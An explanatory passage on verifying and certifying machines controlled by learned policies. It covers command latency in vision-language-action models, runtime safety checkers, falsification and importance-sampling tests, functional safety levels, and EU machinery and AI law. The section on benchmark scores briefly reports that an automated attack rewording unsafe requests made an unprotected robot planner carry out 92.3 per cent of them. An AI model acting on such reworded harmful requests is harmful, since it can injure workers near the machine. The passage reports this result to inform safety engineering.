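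A plant's need for these measures depends largely on how long its commands wait before they are carried out. In a production log from one job shop, fewer than 1 per cent of decisions taken at random idle times went out of date within a minute, compared with 14 per cent of those taken the moment a machine became idle. After an hour, between 5 and 43 per cent were out of date, depending on when the plant made its decisions. Waiting minutes for an operator's confirmation can therefore matter far more than a network delay of a few milliseconds.

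### Approvals that expire

A checker can also give each approval its own time limit. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) calculate this limit by dividing the safety margin by the margin's average recent change per control period.

Suppose the transport robot is 2.0 m from the pallet. After holding its speed for one more period, it would still have a margin of 1.04 m. Each further period uses 0.32 m of that margin, so the approval lasts three periods, or 0.6 s, and is still valid after a delay of 0.3 s. If the robot is 1.0 m from the pallet, the margin is only 0.04 m and the approval expires within the first period.

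The method can overestimate how long the margin will last if conditions change suddenly. Suppose the pallet is on a cart moving ahead of the robot, so the margin has been changing by only 0.05 m per period, and the cart then stops. The method gives the newest change a weight of 0.1, so its average rises only to 0.077 m per period. At that rate, the same margin of 1.04 m would last 13 periods, or 2.6 s, but the robot would use it up in 0.65 s. Capping the time limit reduces this danger, but Shraga and colleagues describe their method as a heuristic, not a safety certificate.

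The researchers tested the method on five simulated computing systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. After a delay of eight simulation steps, between 3.4 and 24.7 per cent of correct approvals had become wrong. With the time limits, the range fell to 0–1.8 per cent. In the sensor network, the only system for which they compared performance, the time limits did not reduce the average reward, whereas a fixed deadline for all approvals reduced it from −960 to −1,200. The approvals in this test came from a reference program with the right answers, so the results don't show how the method would work with a language model that also makes mistakes.

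Time limits based on a margin suit quantities that drift, such as a temperature or a distance. They don't protect against someone pressing the pause button, because a running line gives no sign that it is about to be stopped. A plant with both kinds of condition needs versions as well as time limits.

### Blocks of motion from vision-language-action models

The commands in a vision-language-action model's block are already old when they arrive. They grow older during execution because robots typically finish a block before they process the next observation, as *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, notes. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, give the average age of the images behind a command, measured in control periods, as

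(H − 1)/2 + L

Here H is the number of commands the robot executes from each block, and L is the model's computing delay. If the transport robot executed five commands per block and the delay were two periods, the average age would be four periods, or 0.8 s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.28 m in that time.

A robot arm can pause while the model computes the next block, but a vehicle moving at 1.6 m/s can't, so it continues with the old one. When the new block arrives, its first commands are already out of date. *DynamicVLA* (2026) therefore skips every command whose intended time has passed. The remaining commands then run at the right time, but the images they are based on are no newer. Starting a new calculation as soon as the last one finishes reduces the average age to (3L − 1)/2 periods, or 0.5 s in the example, but requires more computing.

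Wen and colleagues measured the effect of delay on simulated robot arms. When the task was to set a bowl within 3 cm of the centre of a plate moving at only 0.1 m/s, a delay of 100 ms cut the success rate from 71.5 to 40.5 per cent. Success at picking up a moving bowl fell less, from 86.5 to 74.0 per cent. Even a 200 ms delay made little difference when the targets were almost stationary, so a model can do well on a benchmark with stationary objects and still fail at a moving conveyor.

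The location of the computer also affects the success rate. For a plate moving at 0.075 m/s, the same model succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts with the 38 ms delay of a nearby server, and in 41.5 per cent with the 218 ms delay of a distant cloud server. Both figures are for the best execution schedule at that delay, and they measure task success, not safety.

Old and new blocks of commands can also conflict, which makes the robot jerk. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) keep the commands that the robot will carry out before the new block is ready unchanged, and have the model fit the rest of the block to them. In *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) do something similar with less computation. In simulated tasks such as throwing and catching, the success rate without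 correction fell from 91.5 to 49.0 per cent as the delay grew from zero to four steps. With their method, it was 68.3 per cent at four steps.

The barrier in this method limits how far the new commands depart from the old ones. It takes no account of obstacles, so despite its name it isn't a safety filter. If a person steps in front of the robot while the model is computing, a smooth transition may continue the old motion towards that person.

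Some systems check a block just before execution. *PACT-VLA* (2026) compares it with a new observation. *ChunkVLA-AM* (2026), a robot controller for additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), rejects outdated blocks and commands that arrive after an emergency stop, then discards the rest of the block. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) applies a barrier filter to the whole block at once, which produces smoother corrections than filtering each command separately. But the transport robot would still start the fifth command in a block 0.8 s after such a check.

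Checking every command with fresh measurements avoids this, and it can be fast enough. In *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), the model took 243 ms to compute a block of eight commands. Finding the obstacles and the target in the camera images took about 38 ms, and the safety filter's optimisation took 11 ms. At 1.6 m/s, the transport robot travels 0.08 m in the roughly 49 ms these two steps take, and its filter can subtract that from the measured distance before approving the next command.

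## Testing and certifying the complete system

Each method so far checks one part of the system and makes assumptions about the rest. Suppose the transport robot's safety filter and laser scanner both work correctly, but the filter is designed for distances measured from the front bumper, while the scanner measures from its own position 0.2 m behind the bumper. At a reading of 1.0 m, the filter permits its usual +0.22 m/s². The bumper is only 0.8 m from the pallet, so the robot hits the pallet at 0.89 m/s, even if it brakes fully from the next period on. A proof about either part alone would miss this error, but a single test drive towards a cardboard box would reveal it.

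According to the National Academies' committee, a major part of verification is determining whether very different components are safe when combined. SOTER's drone simulations show the need for this, because the monitor made the right decision before every crash but the computer ran the fallback too late.

### What tests of the assembled system can find

Simulation lets engineers try thousands of approaches to a pallet without damaging anything, but it usually replaces the real computer, network and brakes with models. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real controller runs against a simulated plant, which exposes late messages and mismatched units. Engineers can find a worn brake or a scanner mounted at the wrong height only by testing the real machine.

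Engineers also cause faults deliberately. They can unplug a sensor, delay a message or overload the processor, then test whether the robot still stops in time. In one study covered by Newcomb and Ochoa's review of formal methods, researchers flipped individual bits in a neural network's stored weights to mimic a memory fault, then checked which safety properties failed.

A review of studies that applied formal methods to machine learning suggests that research papers rarely include tests on real equipment. It covers 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025, selected from 916 screened papers. Many of the evaluations used small benchmarks from a single field and had no real-world validation. Seven studies explicitly discussed their limitations, six did so partially, and 33 did not. Almost all of the studies applied formal methods only after training had finished.

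In one study outside the laboratory, researchers flew an aircraft with a collision-avoidance network and a runtime monitor. The monitor evaluated the network's flight plan and had a safe backup planner. The researchers proved that the logic for choosing between the network and the backup was correct.

The review covers only peer-reviewed work from four digital libraries, and its search terms had to include "testing" or "traditional verification", so it could have missed trials that companies ran without publishing a paper. Even so, plant operators can't assume that a method with a sound proof has already worked on equipment like theirs.

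### Searching for failures

Random testing mostly covers easy cases. Falsification searches for failures by using the result of each simulated run to choose the next one. It needs a score that falls as a run gets closer to a violation, and the robustness value from signal temporal logic works well as that score.

For example, an engineer might test the command "hold speed, then brake fully" starting at 1.0 m and 1.6 m/s, while varying the braking rate and the delay before the brakes respond.

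| Extra delay | Actual braking | Spare distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m/s² | 0.040 m |
| 0.02 s | 2.00 m/s² | 0.008 m |
| None | 1.95 m/s² | 0.024 m |
| 0.02 s | 1.95 m/s² | −0.008 m |

Either fault alone is harmless, but together they cause a collision. Pass-or-fail results from the first three runs don't reveal this, but the spare distance shrinks with each fault, so a search that records it tries more of both.

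A failure found this way does occur in the simulator, and engineers can examine it. But because the search targets bad cases, the number of failures it finds can't be used to estimate how often they will occur in operation. If it finds none, there may still be failures in cases it didn't test. Some researchers combine search with proof. In another study from the review, an algorithm proposed regions of inputs that might be unsafe, and a neural-network verifier then checked whether each region violated the safety property.

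### Estimating how often rare failures occur

Suppose the robot hits a pallet only if the floor is wet and the camera overstates the distance by more than 0.1 m. If each condition occurs independently in one approach in 1,000, the robot collides on average once in a million approaches. A simulation of a million ordinary approaches has a 37 per cent chance of containing no collision.

Importance sampling makes the rare conditions common and then corrects for this. The engineer simulates wet floors in half the runs and large camera errors in half, so about a quarter of the runs end in a collision. Each condition is now 500 times as common as in reality, so each collision counts as only 1/250,000 of one. In 1,000 runs, about 250 collisions give

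250 / 250,000 = 0.001 collisions per 1,000 runs

or one in a million. The estimate has a standard error of about 5 per cent. Ordinary simulation would need more than 300 million runs to be as precise.

The main weakness is that the assumed probabilities may be wrong. Suppose reflections from a wet floor also cause large errors in the camera's distance measurements on one wet approach in ten. The true rate would then be one in 10,000, but the calculation would still give one in a million, with the same small standard error.

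Importance sampling also requires engineers to know which conditions cause the failure. If they don't, they can use splitting, which requires only a measure of how close a run is to failing. The simulator saves the runs whose spare distance falls below a first threshold, copies them and runs the copies towards the next threshold. If there are six thresholds and one run in ten passes at each stage, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, again one in a million, and the engineer needs only about 1,000 partial runs per threshold.

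A method by Cleaveland and colleagues, which Newcomb and Ochoa describe, explicitly allows for simulator errors. It records the smallest margin in each run and estimates a measure of the worst cases, such as the average over the worst 5 per cent. It then subtracts the largest amount by which the real system could differ from the simulation. If the worst 50 of 1,000 approaches had an average margin of 0.06 m and the real robot's deviation could reach 0.05 m, only 0.01 m would remain, before a further deduction for the limited number of runs. Estimating that deviation reliably still requires measurements on the real robot.

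### Why benchmark scores are not accident rates

Tests of embodied models, which control robots or other physical agents, often count how many unsafe requests the model carries out. The result depends heavily on the choice of requests. In the RoboGuard tests, for example, the share of unsafe requests that the unprotected planner carried out rose from 1.3 to 92.3 per cent when an automated attack reworded them.

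A plant would have to know how often such requests occur to turn either figure into an accident rate. If a confused operator made one plainly worded harmful request a year, a planner with a 1.3 per cent failure rate would carry one out about once every 77 years, but an attacker with access to the planner could probably get one carried out on the first day.

A perfect score on a small benchmark is also weak evidence. The RoboGuard tests ran 210 trials per attack. If a planner takes no unsafe actions in 210 independent trials, its true rate of unsafe actions on the same kind of request could still be as high as 1.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A benchmark of this size can show that a planner is unsafe, or that one guard blocks more attacks than another, but not that failures are rare enough for a machine that makes thousands of decisions an hour.

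### The limit of counting failure-free hours

Operating the complete system avoids the question of which test cases to choose, because the plant supplies them. If dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

P = e^(−λT)

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that λ is below a given limit, T has to be long enough that a system exactly at the limit would have had only a 5 per cent chance of surviving without a failure. This gives

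T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Testing against a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours takes about 3 million failure-free hours. Running around the clock, one robot would need 342 years and a thousand robots would need 125 days. If one failure occurs, even by chance, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 198 days for the thousand robots.

The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same. A thousand robots with the same software share its errors, and if they run only from May to early September, they never operate on a frosty loading dock. Adding more robots to that test wouldn't show whether the software fails on frost.

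SOTER's trial, long by research standards, covered 104 simulated hours and had 34 crashes. Even with no crashes, a trial of that length could support only a claim that the crash rate was below about 0.03 per hour, which is nearly 30,000 times the limit above. A thousand simulators running at 100 times normal speed could complete 3 million hours in 30 hours, but the result would apply only to the simulated robot.

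Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) state in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that if engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another n hours without one is about 50 per cent. The target for catastrophic failures in commercial aircraft is no more than one in a billion hours, and it would take about 115,000 years to support that figure by testing alone.

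Aircraft manufacturers combine testing with reviews and proofs. If the reviews and proofs make engineers 95 per cent confident that a system contains no dangerous faults, then after n hours without failure, another 10n failure-free hours are likely. Bloomfield and Rushby combine this reasoning with gradual deployment. A manufacturer that expects 100,000 operating hours in the first year, roughly eleven machines running continuously, needs only 10,000 test hours beforehand. Experience from the first year then supports a larger fleet in the second.

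The tenfold gain depends on the prior confidence, which comes from understanding why the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that machine-learning components can justify such confidence, because nobody understands why a large network works. A braking filter with a few lines of code could justify it, which is a strong practical reason to base the safety argument on the checker rather than the policy.

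### How functional safety allocates trust

Functional safety is the engineering discipline for control systems that must work correctly to prevent harm. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, applies to electronic and programmable systems in many industries. Engineers identify each safety function, such as "stop when someone enters the protected zone", and assign it a safety integrity level (SIL) based on the risk it must reduce. The National Academies' committee gives traffic lights as a possible example of SIL 1, the lowest level, and electronic flight controls as an example of SIL 4. Higher levels usually require more redundancy, more rigorous testing and stricter design rules.

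ISO 13849, the corresponding standard for machine controls, uses performance levels (PL) from a to e. Both standards limit the average rate of dangerous failures, which are failures that would stop the safety function from working. The table shows the limits for functions that a machine uses often or continuously, and how long a system would have to run without such a failure to support each limit if failure counts were the only evidence.

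| Dangerous failures per hour, below | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 | Failure-free hours | Time for 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | SIL 1 | PL b | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in a million | SIL 2 | PL d | 3 million | 125 days |
| 1 in 10 million | SIL 3 | PL e | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100 million | SIL 4 | None | 300 million | 34 years |

To certify an emergency stop, manufacturers calculate the rate of dangerous hardware failures from component data and the circuit's structure, rather than running a thousand machines for 125 days. A relay that fails dangerously once in 100 years has a rate of 1.1 failures per million hours, which narrowly misses the limit for PL d. Adding a second relay that can also stop the motor, and a test that detects when either relay sticks, brings the rate well below that limit. For software, the standards rely mainly on a controlled development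 process.

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, sets functional safety requirements for robot arms and the cells around them, including functions that enforce the separation distance from people. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless vehicles like the transport robot.

These standards allow most of a machine to remain untrusted. The robot's policy needs no SIL if a certified scanner and brake circuit can stop the robot whatever the policy does. If the scanner alone reduces the risk to people enough, the safety filter needs no SIL either and can run on an ordinary computer to prevent unnecessary stops. If engineers rely on the filter in the hazard analysis, the filter, its sensors, its computer and its connection to the brakes all need the required integrity.

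The calculation for relays does not apply to a neural network. A relay fails because it wears out, while a network can miss a person even when no part is broken. The committee notes that ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, addresses this kind of hazard, in which a system works as designed but meets a situation beyond its abilities. A low hardware failure rate for the computer that runs a network therefore does not show how often the network is wrong.

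### Whether a learned component may be the safety function

The simplest policy is to keep learned components out of safety functions and certify only the conventional equipment around them. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) recommends this policy, while accepting that AI can make warehouses more productive. CISA's advice on language models is similar. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "dependability perspective" for the general approach of putting as little trust as possible in AI and surrounding it with simpler guards that engineers fully understand.

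Bloomfield and Rushby also explain the limits of this approach. A guard often has to perceive the surroundings, and sometimes only a learned component can do so. The transport robot's scanner can detect that something is 1.0 m away, but it can't tell a worker from a stack of boxes. The forklift in the trailer has the same problem telling walls from cargo. A scanner that measures only near the floor may also miss someone leaning into the vehicle's path from a platform, in which case excluding learned perception would leave that person less protected.

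The alternative, the trustworthiness perspective, is to seek assurance for the learned component itself, which is difficult because of the amount of evidence required. Suppose people step into a vehicle's path ten times an hour, and the vehicle is allowed to miss one at most once in a million hours. A learned detector acting alone could then miss at most one person in 10 million. Supporting that rate by counting misses would take 30 million encounters without a miss.

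An independent scanner that catches 99 people in 100 would ease the detector's requirement to one miss in 100,000, which would take 300,000 encounters without a miss to show. This holds only if the detector performs equally well on the people the scanner misses. The scanner cannot detect the person leaning from a platform, so the detector must meet the original requirement for that hazard. Testers therefore need enough examples of such cases, which are the reason the plant bought the detector.

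Bloomfield and Rushby see a continuum between the two positions. A first guard might use machine learning and be checked by a simpler guard, and designers could restrict the learned part to narrowly defined conditions. Designers can also restrict what the detector can change. If it can only make the vehicle slow down earlier, missing a person does little harm, as long as nobody has weakened another safeguard because the detector is there. A detector that can mute the scanner is part of the safety function and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

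Conventional equipment is much easier to justify for the robot's approach to a pallet, because a scanner and the braking formula are enough. In the trailer, the options are to certify learned perception, keep people out or accept a very slow forklift. Keeping people out with a locked gate may be the cheapest option, but it isn't always practical.

### Standards for AI and European law

International standards leave both routes open. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), describes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It provides guidance but sets no requirements.

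Its planned successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, keeps the same scope, according to BSI, the British standards body. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, "Requirements", as a project in May 2024. Part 3, which gives examples, had reached the committee-draft stage by 2026, and ISO/IEC scheduled its comment period to close on 11 April. Manufacturers can use such drafts to prepare but can't yet certify a product to them as a finished specification.

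The EU's new Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions. The regulation doesn't ban learned safety functions. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of machinery for which an outside body must assess conformity. Two of them concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in to ensure a safety function.

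The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after delivery, or could also include the far more common networks that learn during development and then stay fixed. On the narrow reading, a manufacturer might avoid compulsory outside assessment of a person detector by freezing its weights. This would be odd, since a frozen network can also miss people, although it at least remains the network that the manufacturer tested.

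The European Union also amended the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, through a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. The amendments postpone the duties for "high-risk" systems and move most of the duties for machinery into the Machinery Regulation.

| Rules | Earlier date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 14 January 2027 | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in electricity or water supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
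| AI Act: high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI requirements for machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |

The European Commission still has to write the requirements in the last row. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that their practical effect will depend on the exact wording. A machine sold in early 2027 will therefore have to meet the regulation's general health and safety requirements before the AI-specific ones exist. In the meantime, manufacturers may use harmonised standards adopted under the AI Act to show conformity.

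The amended AI Act defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, explains that AI used solely for purposes such as optimisation or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that only reduces a cooling plant's energy use would probably fall outside the definition. The transport robot's policy is harder to classify. If a certified scanner stops the robot whatever the policy does, the manufacturer can argue that an error by the policy endangers nobody, but this argument doesn't hold for hazards the scanner can't detect.

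### Approval after retraining and updates

*The Future Of Physical AI Will Be Built On Trust* (Bouvier, 2026) names software updates as a new challenge for safety validation because they can change a machine's behaviour without visibly changing the machine. Strictly speaking, failure-free hours under the old policy provide no direct evidence about the new one. A fleet of a thousand robots whose policy changes every month collects only about 730,000 hours per version. Even without a single failure, those hours support an upper limit of about four dangerous failures per million hours, so the fleet never reaches the limit of one per million.

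Hours for an unchanged checker carry over better to a new policy because the checker's code and proof stay the same, but they don't carry over completely. The new policy may drive faster, approach pallets from other angles and rely on the brakes more often, so it can expose faults that the old one never triggered. Engineers should at least compare how often the checker intervenes, and in which states, before and after an update.

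A plant can also run the new version in parallel before giving it control. In one vehicle study from Newcomb and Ochoa's review, several retrained models receive the same inputs as the active one, and monitors check all of them against formulas in signal temporal logic. If a retrained model proves safer or more robust, it replaces the active model and becomes the baseline for the next update.

Parallel running can reveal a bad command without anyone getting hurt. But the vehicle carries out only the active model's commands, so the new model is never tested in the situations its own commands would create. Suppose the new policy for the transport robot always brakes slightly later than the old one. In parallel running, the old policy still controls the braking, so the new one is never tested at the higher speeds and shorter distances that its later braking would produce. Simulation and a limited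 trial have to cover those situations.

The trial should grow slowly. Ten robots running the new version for a week without a failure accumulate 1,680 hours. If nothing else is known about the version, Bloomfield and Rushby's rule gives it about an even chance of running another 1,680 hours without a failure. A thousand robots would run that many hours in 1 hour and 41 minutes, so a jump from ten robots to the full fleet relies almost entirely on the other evidence.

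The law can also require a new assessment. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, the Machinery Regulation clarifies that a "substantial modification" includes digital changes that the manufacturer didn't plan for and that create a new hazard or increase a risk enough to require further protection. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, warns that those who modify machinery will have to assess the risk. A plant that retrains a supplier's policy on its own data could therefore take on duties that used to belong to the supplier.

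The AI Act has a similar trigger for the high-risk systems it covers directly. A system design already on the market before the new rules apply can generally stay there without meeting them until it is significantly changed. Retraining with the same method on a few more weeks of data may not count as a significant change, but giving a network direct control of the valves when it previously only recommended settings very likely would.
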